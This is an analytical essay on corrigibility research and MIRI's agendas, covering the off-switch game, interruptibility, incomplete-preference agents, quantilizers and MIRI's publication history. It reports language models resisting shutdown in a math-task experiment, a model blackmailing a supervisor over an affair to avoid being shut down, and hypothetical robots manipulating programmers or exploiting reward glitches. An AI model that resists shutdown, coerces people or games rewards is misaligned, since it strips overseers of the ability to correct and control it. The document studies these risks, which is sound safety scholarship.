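The last result answers the worry that any sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption. But the proof requires that the probability of an interruption working rise no faster than $1-1/\log(t+1)$. At that rate, with natural logarithms, the probability reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps and 99% after more than $10^{43}$. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether it could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

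A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to disable the button or to keep it working. It also doesn't prepare for an interruption it knows is coming, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell suggested that a robot might welcome an off switch if it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Let $U$ be the plan's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. If the person always decides correctly, then

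$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

so letting the person decide is at least as good as either alternative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth –10. Going ahead has an expected value of 4. Letting the person decide has an expected value of 7, because the person stops the plan if it is bad.

But if the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth $7-10e$, which is better than going ahead only if $e$ is below 30%. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring $9.9-10e$, so it defers only to a person who is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is completely sure, it won't defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

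Later work supports this pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx program, characterizes the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch when facing a fully rational person, but that with a less rational person it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

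MIRI objected that uncertainty about the goal helps only if the programmers have set up that uncertainty correctly. In an example from *Corrigibility*, programmers tell an agent to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain about some things, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and will try to find out, but it still resists attempts to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. Taylor and colleagues likewise argued that uncertainty can counteract the incentive to resist but doesn't remove it. If the system becomes confident of something false, the incentive returns at once.

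Ryan Carey developed the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Carey argued that the robot obeys a shutdown command because it learns something from the command about which actions are valuable, and that programmers can remove this incentive by misspecifying the possible reward functions. He wanted shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module.

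In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad is more optimistic about deference. He argues that an urgent request to stop is good evidence that something terrible will happen otherwise, so a system with any concern for what people want should take it seriously. Expecting a catastrophe requires assuming that the system is badly confused about human preferences or hardly cares about them. He compares this with his dog, who doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

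MIRI's example involves this sort of confusion, since the agent has learned to discount people's objections. Deference is a good safeguard when a system roughly understands what people want, but corrigibility is supposed to work even when the system is badly wrong about that. Thorstad is right that this doesn't establish how often training produces systems that are so badly wrong.

### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

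Elliott Thornley gave a more general argument that shutdown is a problem. As Thorstad describes it, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it reasons backwards from later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

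So an agent that reliably leaves the button alone can't prefer either prospect to the other. Indifference would be enough, but it is fragile, as the robot's lottery win showed. The preferential gaps in Thornley's criticism of coherence theorems are more robust, because a small improvement to one option needn't create a preference for it. Thornley therefore proposes agents with preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten sandwiches to nine if both trajectories are equally long, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many sandwiches the long one yields.

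The next table extends the sandwich example by letting the robot make a few sandwiches before an early shutdown.

| First action | Chance of early shutdown | Sandwiches in a short run | Sandwiches in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 50% | 3 | 10 |
| Talk the programmers out of pressing | 10% | 2 | 9 |

An expected utility maximizer talks to the programmers, because doing so yields 8.3 sandwiches on average instead of 6.5. An agent that compares its options separately for each length works instead, because talking would mean one fewer sandwich in both cases. If talking didn't reduce the number of sandwiches, the second agent would be indifferent.

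Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind with reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that gave them more time. The training reward shrank if an agent kept choosing the same length of run. Thorstad reports the two measures of success:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\mathbb{E}^*[C \mid l]}$$

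where $P(l)$ is the probability that a run has length $l$, $C$ is the number of coins collected, and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average for the best possible policy at that length. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that what makes such agents safe also makes them perform poorly. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A conventional agent always presses the button for the long run and gets 100, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent's Usefulness is still perfect because it collects every coin it can in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually mean something else by "usefulness".

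Training an AI system not to seek more running time has a real drawback, since many good plans involve keeping a machine running longer. This drawback is hard to avoid entirely, because an agent that will do anything at all to gain more time has a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting resistance is weak. However, he considers only whether a system would resist if continuing to run meant an existential catastrophe. Corrigibility in the 2014 agenda requires more, since programmers also have to correct ordinary mistakes long before that point.

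Thorstad also doubts one of the theorem's assumptions. He argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

### Whether trained systems resist shutdown

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that training could easily produce agents that avoid shutdown. In their model, training fixes what an agent does in situations it has met but leaves its rewards in new situations open, and every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favors shutdown, swapping the rewards of these two outcomes gives another function that was just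 as likely to result from training. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, this second function favors avoiding shutdown. The more states there are that the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to shut down.

Thorstad replies that real networks apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if albino snakes never came up in training. This is a strong objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't show that obedience to shutdown requests also carries over to new cases, and researchers have tested that directly.

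By Thorstad's account, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the most comprehensive of these tests. They gave 13 leading language models a series of math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

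The researchers then added instructions to comply with the shutdown:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Compliance takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives only the figures for Grok 4 in the last two rows.)

Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown can arise in some leading models and be hard to eliminate. Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising because the researchers told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think shutdown mattered more. He adds that the test covers a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one model. That last point is fair only for the runs with an added instruction, since three models resisted almost every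 time without one.

In another experiment, which Anthropic reported with the release of Claude 4 in 2025, the model read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. The model did more than carry on with its work, but the situation was much more contrived than in the earlier tests.

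Researchers also define resistance differently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines it for grading the replies of fine-tuned chat models. The definition covers pleading, bargaining, trying to delay the decision and asking for a backup copy, however politely, but not mere sentiment about being switched off. Grading replies this way measures what a model writes in a conversation. A model could plead and then stop, or say that it accepts shutdown and keep working, so rates from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

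The main dispute is about why the models in the math test kept going. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting. The models also didn't resist when told that the operators would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one.

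A system trying to preserve itself should have resisted replacement more strongly, so this result counts against self-preservation as the cause. It is weaker evidence about whether the models were too intent on finishing the task, because the explanation also made clear that the operators wanted the task interrupted. Ambiguity doesn't fully excuse Grok 4, since the instruction to comply with shutdown was clear enough for GPT-5 and o3 to follow, and people can't count on finding the right wording in an emergency.

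## What each agenda assumed about coherent agents

Soares and colleagues stipulated that the sandwich robot in the shutdown problem maximizes expected utility, which doesn't amount to a forecast that real systems will. Researchers can assume a coherent agent for several reasons, and their reason determines how much their agenda depends on the assumption.

### Four uses of the assumption

- Prediction: advanced AI will in fact have coherent preferences, or come close enough that people should expect it to have a maximizer's incentives.
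- Model: researchers assume a maximizer because the mathematics is manageable, as a physicist might assume a surface without friction.
- Standard: coherence is part of reasoning or choosing well, so designers should aim for it.
- Danger: a system that maximizes a slightly wrong goal can do enormous harm, so designers should keep it from maximizing.

A researcher can accept some of these and reject others. For example, a researcher can use the model without accepting the prediction, or reject the prediction and still worry about the danger, since a company might build a maximizer on purpose. Thornley's argument that incomplete preferences need not put an agent at a disadvantage counts against the prediction and, to some extent, the standard, but not against the model or the danger.

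The table sorts the topics of both agendas by these uses. The 2014 entries follow the revised text by Soares and Fallenstein, and the 2016 entries follow Taylor and colleagues. "None" means the problem as stated doesn't depend on whether the system's preferences are coherent.

| Use of coherence | Topic | Agenda | Evidence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and danger | Corrigibility | 2014 | By default, agents have incentives to preserve their own preferences |
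| Prediction and danger | Averting instrumental incentives | 2016 | Highly capable systems "should be expected to pursue" certain strategies |
| Danger | Domesticity | 2014 | An agent limited to its own hardware might use its motherboard as a radio |
| Danger | Conservative concepts | 2016 | An optimizer may satisfy its goal with a strange edge case |
| Danger | Impact measures | 2016 | A system building a house might destroy other houses for materials |
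| Danger | Mild optimization | 2016 | The goal is a system that optimizes no more than it has to |
| Standard | Decision theory | 2014 | An ideal theory would give real agents something to approximate |
| Standard | Logical uncertainty | 2014 | Limited reasoners can't be fully coherent but can approximate coherence |
| Standard | Vingean reflection | 2014 | An agent should be able to justify trust in a smarter successor |
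| Model | Realistic world-models | 2014 | A utility function measures how well an agent does |
| Model | Utility indifference | 2014 | The question is about "agents maximizing that utility function" |
| Model | Generalizable environmental goals | 2016 | A utility function measures how close a state is to the goal |
| Model of people | Operator modeling | 2014 | Methods that treat the operator as maximizing a reward are "a good start" |
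| Model of people, rejected | Robust human imitation | 2016 | The assumption that people optimize a reward function is "faulty" |
| None | Ambiguity identification | Both | The problem is what the training data leave unsettled |
| None | Multi-level world-models, normative uncertainty | 2014 | The questions are about models of the world and moral claims |
| None | Informed oversight | 2016 | A system less intelligent than its overseer can still plagiarize |

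The topics that treat coherence as a standard all come from the 2014 agenda, and most of the topics that treat it only as a danger come from the 2016 agenda. Both agendas include the prediction about coherence.

Some of the entries are debatable. Vingean reflection is mainly about sound reasoning, and it involves coherent preferences only because its formal versions compare expected utilities. In decision theory, the standard applies to how an agent chooses given its preferences, which the model assumes are coherent.

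### The utility function in the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein use a utility function to explain why the problem of computer intelligence may seem easy to define. One writes down some preferences as a utility function and works out the expected utility of running a given agent. They then list what this leaves out, such as which possible worlds to consider. The function here scores the agent from outside, so the agent itself could be any program, including one without consistent preferences.

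Their example of such a score is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which rates an agent by how well it learns about an unfamiliar environment and maximizes reward there. Even a program that acts at random gets a rating, though a low one. Soares and Fallenstein valued the approach but not this score, because an agent could do very well on it by seizing control of its own observations.

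The 2014 agent foundations agenda states no coherence theorem in its main text. It mentions Abraham Wald only in a list of people who have studied decision theory, though Yudkowsky later cited Wald's theorem as the real argument for coherence. It uses the word "coherent" only for probabilities of logical sentences.

They make the prediction in their introduction, citing Omohundro for the claim that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources. They infer that superintelligent agents would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using. This inference requires only an agent that has goals in the world and is good at finding means to them. It doesn't depend on Omohundro's argument that capable systems come to act on a utility function. For example, the professor who paid the dean \$60 had circular preferences, but he would still have had many uses for more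 money.

Soares and Fallenstein also did not expect capable systems to reason ideally. They considered causal reasoning flawed but thought it might be good enough for a smarter-than-human system. This was one of their reasons for working on decision theory. If capability guaranteed good reasoning, designers could leave that work to the system.

The original 2014 text relies on coherence no more than the revision does. Soares and Fallenstein started from the same utility function in the original and cited Omohundro for the same point. They rejected having a system that makes "good enough" decisions develop a better decision theory because they thought people didn't yet know enough to do this safely, though they didn't claim that such a system was impossible.

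### Coherent preferences that aren't enough

Soares and Fallenstein's companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, shows most clearly that the maximizer is a model, since it assumes a utility function only for simplicity. They also say that an agent that follows causal decision theory exactly is impractical, because it would need complete knowledge of the world and would have to evaluate every possible action. They study such an agent to find out what practical methods based on causal reasoning would be approximating.

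Soares and Fallenstein's main example shows that coherent preferences leave much of an agent's behavior undetermined. An agent that follows causal decision theory is going to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before it is copied, it would give up anything less than a point to rewrite itself to cooperate, but afterwards it expects the same change to lose it a point. It wants more points at both times, and its preferences satisfy every axiom, but the way it works out the consequences of its actions has changed. They use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its method for evaluating counterfactuals, and they argue that designers have to get both right.

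This also weakens one step in the argument from coherence to AI risk, the claim that capable systems will fix flaws that hurt their performance. Soares and Fallenstein agree with Omohundro that an intelligent system has incentives to improve how it makes decisions. But an agent improves itself by the standards it already has, which is why their example of an agent that uses causal decision theory remains vulnerable to blackmail by anyone with an old copy of its code.

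### Goals and maximizing in the 2016 agenda

Taylor and colleagues set a low bar for having goals and beliefs. They say a system has goals if it optimizes an objective function, and has beliefs about a rich and complex subject if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, even if its probabilities are inconsistent. They cite von Neumann and Morgenstern once, in a footnote on the origin of the term "utility function".

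The 2016 agenda's prediction about incentives is at least as strong as the 2014 agenda's. It lists five strategies from Omohundro that would help with most objectives: preventing anyone from changing the system's goals, avoiding destruction, using resources more efficiently, acquiring more resources and becoming smarter. It also quotes Stuart Russell, who attributes a preference for survival and resources to "any sufficiently capable intelligent system", without the 2014 agenda's qualification that this holds for most goals.

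"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", the 2016 agenda, concludes that a conservative, low-impact and mildly optimizing superintelligence would be much easier to use safely than one that literally tries to maximize an objective. This assumes that a system can be superintelligent without being a maximizer. MIRI expected instrumental incentives to arise by default but hoped that a different design would avoid them.

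The danger also shows up in systems much simpler than the agents of decision theory. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that is rewarded for its score in a video game. If it finds a glitch that produces very high scores, it exploits the glitch and ignores the parts of the game that its programmers care about. A more capable learner is more likely to find the glitch, so improving the system can make it worse at playing the game as intended. The example requires a score and a good search for ways to raise it, but no proof that the learner's preferences are complete or transitive.

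The agendas differ more in how they treat human coherence. Soares and Fallenstein thought inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people maximize a reward, was a promising start that left many questions open. Taylor and colleagues doubted that it would scale safely because they considered this assumption faulty.

The two agendas also differed on whether a solution had to be practical. In the companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein sought a decision procedure that nobody could ever run, because stating it would show that people understood the problem. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory if it worked in theory but required too many resources to use in practice.

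### If advanced AI never maximizes expected utility

If the prediction is false, and even very capable systems have gaps and inconsistencies in their preferences that no utility function can represent, some of the work in the two agendas would no longer apply, while some would be unaffected.

Logical induction doesn't require a reasoner to have coherent preferences, or any preferences, because its criterion applies to the reasoner's probabilities. The criterion uses traders' profits to define which sets of probabilities are bad. A quantilizer, an agent with preferential gaps and an ordinary mathematician all have to judge claims they haven't had time to prove. Finding that a neural network had coherent preferences wouldn't settle whether the theory is useful for understanding that network.

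The shutdown problem, as distinct from the proposed solution, doesn't require the agent to be a maximizer. In the first version of the sandwich example, talking the programmers out of pressing the button meant the robot made nine sandwiches instead of 10, but it cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. Suppose the robot is instead a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least an 80% chance of producing nine sandwiches. If a press leaves it with fewer than nine, it has to reject the honest plan and manipulate the programmers.

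Utility indifference requires an agent that maximizes expected utility. Its correction term has no effect on a system that doesn't compare expected utilities, such as a network that has learned to finish whatever it starts. Soares and Fallenstein hoped only that insights from this toy problem would generalize. Thornley's approach to shutdown instead depends on agents having incomplete preferences. His agents become more plausible if the prediction of coherent agents is false, but utility indifference becomes harder to use.

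A quantilizer, which was proposed as an alternative to a maximizer, can be useful even if maximizers never appear, because developers can get extreme results out of a system that has no coherent preferences. For example, they might sample 10,000 answers from a language model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, which favors answers that the reward model overrates. A quantilizer limits this kind of selection. Its bound on hidden costs depends only on no action becoming more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before selection, so the bound holds for any score that ranks the actions, even one that changes from day to day.

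Informed oversight is the problem that depends least on coherence. If plagiarized novels get high ratings, training will encourage plagiarism whether or not the system's preferences are coherent. Some proposed remedies assume more coherence. For example, Saunders's plan to deter cheating with rare but very large penalties works only on a system that weighs the size of a penalty against its probability.

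### Whether a quantilizer breaks the axioms

Quantilizers choose at random, and Taylor and colleagues don't discuss whether this is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The axioms allow an agent to choose at random between options it is indifferent between, but choosing at random between a better option and a worse one is harder to reconcile with them.

Suppose four actions, A, B, C and D, are equally likely under the base distribution and have utilities 10, 9, 0 and 0. A quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ takes A or B with equal probability. If these utilities describe its preferences, those preferences satisfy all four axioms, but the quantilizer doesn't always act on them. It takes B half the time although it prefers A.

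An observer could instead try to infer the quantilizer's preferences from its actions. If C and D become unavailable, and A and B each make up half of the base distribution, the same quantilizer always takes A. Whether it ever takes B therefore depends on two actions it would never take. An agent that maximizes a fixed utility function over these actions can't behave this way, because if B is one of the best of the four, it is also one of the best of the two.

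The argument for quantilizing shows which axiom fails. Taylor and colleagues justify it by imagining the least convenient hidden cost, subject to a limit $k$ on the average cost of an action from the base distribution $\gamma$. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the action whose probability the policy $Q$ has raised the most. The value of the policy is then

$$V(Q) = \sum_a Q(a)\,U(a) \;-\; k\,\max_a \frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

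With $k = 1$, the four actions give these results:

| Policy | Expected utility | Worst expected hidden cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Always B | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| All four, with equal probability | 4.75 | 1 | 3.75 |

A designer who judges policies by $V$ prefers A to B but prefers the coin toss to either. This violates independence. If A is better than B, then replacing half of the chance of A with a chance of B has to make things worse:

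$$A \succ B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succ \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B$$

Completeness and transitivity still hold, because $V$ assigns every policy a number. An expected utility maximizer never needs to randomize, since some single action is always at least as good as any mixture. The designer wants the mixture because it does better when nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

The agent also has to stick to the result of the toss. If the coin lands on B, A still looks one point better. An agent that tosses again whenever it gets B will always end up taking A, which doubles the worst expected hidden cost from 2 to 4. The safety guarantee therefore requires a quantilizer to be resolute in McClennen's sense, which means carrying out its plan even when another option looks better. Gustafsson would count this against the agent's rationality.

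### What MIRI's researchers gave as their reasons

MIRI's researchers gave reasons other than coherence arguments for studying the theory of agents, and Rice and Manheim collected several of their statements. Omohundro's coherence argument does, however, appear on the first page of the 2014 agenda.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2018 that the institute worked on decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updateless choice and coordination revealed gaps in the best available account of good reasoning. In 2021 he described the research as an attempt to remove simplifying assumptions from formal models of agents, such as the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

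"I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world," Abram Demski wrote in 2018, and he was equally doubtful about a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people use such words to describe, and he thought AI safety was close to hopeless while that confusion lasted. This suggests that he didn't study ideal agents because he thought every advanced AI would become one.

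Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that any technique people could adapt for a safe AI would probably have a very simple core, which might take three paragraphs to explain. He didn't expect the complicated parts of a solution to carry over to real systems. He thought the main benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved.

In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares did predict that advanced AI might have goals of its own, but he argued from evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread but produced people who use birth control. He worried that training could likewise produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers trained it for. He added that people don't need "coherent" concepts of optimization to reach AGI by trial and error, since evolution had none. Here "coherent" describes clear thinking by researchers, another sense of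 the word.

Soares also doubted that optimizing well is enough to make a system dangerous. He saw no reason to worry about Deep Blue or AlphaGo taking over the world, even on implausibly powerful computers, because they reason only about a board. Some dangers seemed to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, though he admitted he couldn't say exactly what that means. He hoped the new research would clarify, among other things, whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimization happens inside a system. Mild optimization in the 2016 agenda raises nearly the same problem.

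Soares referred readers to Demski and Scott Garrabrant's write-up on embedded agency for more reasons why existing concepts were inadequate. An agent with incomplete preferences would have most of the difficulties they describe.

One item in the update does point toward coherence. Soares listed the "Gandhi argument" among the ideas that MIRI had helped to develop. It holds that agents who care about consequences will by default keep their preferences. (Gandhi wouldn't take a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed.) The 2014 agenda treats this tendency as a danger, since an agent with the wrong goals will resist correction. Soares listed it as a reason to think that an aligned AI is possible, because an agent with good goals would protect those too.

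These statements don't rule out that coherence arguments had an influence. All were made after the 2014 agenda, and Rice and Manheim chose theirs to illustrate the case for deconfusion. People also tend not to mention assumptions everyone around them shares.

In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues cited the same paper by Omohundro as the 2014 agenda and expected the same incentives, yet they chose to work on classifiers, imitation and human oversight. The belief that capable systems will seek resources and resist correction can explain why both groups were worried, but not why the 2014 group turned to decision theory and logic. Yudkowsky published a defense of coherence arguments in 2017, the year after he co-wrote the machine-learning agenda.

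## Why agent foundations made up most of MIRI's published work

In its annual reviews and strategy posts, MIRI recorded who worked on what, how much progress it expected and how much it thought it had made. These records suggest why MIRI did so much work on decision theory and logic, which beliefs about coherent agents don't seem to explain.

### Counting the papers

MIRI lists 52 publications for 2014 to 2018. The two agendas overlap, and a paper on corrigibility could belong to either, so the table below sorts the publications by the divisions of the 2014 agenda. Each publication counts once, under the year MIRI lists it, even if a journal published it later. Where MIRI has classified a paper, the table uses that classification. For example, MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an overview of its research, puts the paper on convergent instrumental goals under forecasting.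 The table sorts the other papers by subject.

| Year | Highly reliable agent design | Error tolerance and value specification | Agenda overviews | Forecasting, strategy, ethics and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 2015 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2016 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2017 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2018 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 30 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 52 |

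Of the 40 research papers in the first two columns of figures, 30 are on highly reliable agent design. A few classifications are debatable, but moving two or three papers would still leave most of them on that topic. So would counting logical induction once instead of three times (for the full paper, an abridged version and the short account from 2017).

The imbalance began before the 2016 agenda. In 2014 and 2015, 18 of MIRI's 22 research papers were on highly reliable agent design, even though the 2014 agenda had two other divisions. From 2016 to 2018, 12 of 18 papers were on that topic.

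Counting all of the other six papers from those three years as products of the 2016 agenda would overstate its output. Taylor's paper on quantilizers came before the agenda. Armstrong, an author of two others, was only a research associate of MIRI. Only Carey's paper on incorrigibility clearly came from someone MIRI had hired to work on the new agenda. The two papers MIRI features on its research page under error tolerance and value learning are both older than the 2016 agenda.

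A list of papers omits other work, such as Taylor and Carey's posts about online learning and the many posts by MIRI's researchers about decision theory.

### An equal split on paper

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor's program would take up about half of its research effort from then on. In a newsletter, MIRI (2016) described the split as half of the research team on each agenda. Soares, who wrote the announcement, expected MIRI to focus more on error tolerance and value specification in the medium term. He also hoped the new agenda would encourage machine-learning researchers to do more alignment work.

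He named six people who would focus on logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and decision theory over the following months: Benya and Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Five would work on the machine-learning agenda: Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Armstrong and Carey. Soares and Yudkowsky would divide their time between research and explanatory writing.

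The work was split less evenly than the names suggest. Taylor and Critch had also worked on *Logical Induction*, and at least one of them is an author of seven of the 12 papers on highly reliable agent design that MIRI lists for 2016 and 2017, though some of that work was older than the new agenda. By contrast, of the six people assigned to the older agenda, only Garrabrant is an author of a paper on error tolerance or value specification from 2016 to 2018.

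MIRI did make an effort to start the program. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), it held three workshops on each agenda that year and a month-long colloquium with outside speakers such as Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. In September it hired Carey to support Taylor, and he set up software tools for a project with LaVictoire. But MIRI did less research than planned in the second half of the year, partly because it spent so much time writing up results and proposals, including the 2016 agenda. Soares later counted this shortfall among MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

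### Soares's progress ratings

Every year, Soares rated the progress in each area and compared the rating with his prediction. On the scale MIRI later used, 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. His predictions are in parentheses in the table.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
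| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | – (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | – (1) |

The results for 2017 come from a review by MIRI (2018). MIRI had regrouped its topics by then, replacing the first row with "embedded world-models" and the third with "robust delegation". The review also gives a prediction of 3 for 2016 in both rows, which differs from the figures MIRI had published earlier. The table uses the earlier figures.

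These ratings depend on the largest technical result in each area, not on the amount of work. Soares was rating his own researchers as head of MIRI, but he didn't rate every area highly. The two areas that the 2016 agenda covers got the lowest ratings both before and after it came out. Value specification had been a low priority in 2015, so Soares expected little from it that year. He had expected modest progress in error tolerance and was disappointed both times.

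MIRI hadn't seen a major advance in Vingean reflection since late 2012 and had planned to give it less attention in 2016. Then logical induction turned out to solve several outstanding problems about how an agent can trust its successors. MIRI's best result that year opened up new work on the older agenda, even though MIRI had meant to shift toward machine learning.

MIRI's 2017 ratings had no separate entries for the problems of the 2016 agenda. Because robust delegation also included corrigibility and value learning, readers couldn't tell from the ratings how work on the 2016 agenda was going. MIRI's examples of progress on robust delegation included Carey's paper, but MIRI listed its results on successors first.

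### How the machine-learning program declined

By March 2017, MIRI still described its investigations of error tolerance and value specification as very preliminary. It was "extremely pleased" with the 2014 agenda but did not yet know how tractable the 2016 agenda's problems were.

The next strategy post, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), reported that senior staff had come to think advanced AI might arrive sooner. MIRI's reasons were that:

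- AI research was attracting more money and talent.
- Leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at general intelligence.
- Research groups of this kind showed clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any great conceptual advance, which lowered MIRI's estimate of how many such advances other tasks would need.

Soares predicted only limited public progress in both areas of the 2016 agenda for the rest of the year, based on the hours MIRI was putting into them and how hard he thought they were. The post doesn't announce an end to the agenda, but Taylor herself had recently been working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a different question, whether ideal prediction methods such as Solomonoff induction could give rise to subagents with goals of their own. MIRI considered this closest to naturalized induction, a topic from the 2014 agenda.

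According to MIRI, which gave no names or exact dates, the researchers on the 2016 agenda left on good terms during 2017 to work on other projects. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent just under \$2.1 million that year instead of the expected \$2.25 million. Its 2017 hires included Demski and Benson-Tilsen, who had both been on the agent-foundations side of the 2016 plan.

At the end of 2018, MIRI said it had reduced its focus on the 2016 agenda because the work had been "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It still considered the problems highly important and said it kept returning to them.

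That verdict is based on little more than a year of work by a few people, several of whom had other projects. But MIRI had struggled in these areas before, as it had with the shutdown problem.

### Research that MIRI didn't publish

The 2017 strategy post also announced exploratory projects whose results MIRI would keep private at least until late that year. MIRI was unsure whether the results might help people build more capable AI, and it wanted to spare its researchers from weighing that risk for every new idea. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

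Soares explained the policy partly by the risk of speeding up AI and partly by its effect on researchers' thinking. He and others had found that they avoided whole lines of thought because they might later have to decide whether the results were safe to share. In closed retreats, where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private, they could think more freely. He also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished ideas. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors.

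The private research did not continue the 2016 agenda. One of its aims was to find a new basis for optimization, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easier to align from the start. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, adjusting a network's numbers step by step to reduce error. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Soares said MIRI was attacking the same sort of problem it always had, from new angles, and thought that people who weren't excited about logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited about this work either.

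Nobody outside MIRI could judge how well the push begun in 2017 was going. In December 2020, Soares said on MIRI's behalf that it had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and didn't find a technical one it believed in. In 2023 it made policy and public communication a higher priority than research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and was surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction after ChatGPT's release. Its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

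According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in the same year Malo Bourgon became chief executive and Soares moved from executive director to president, and a team for technical research on governance followed in 2024.

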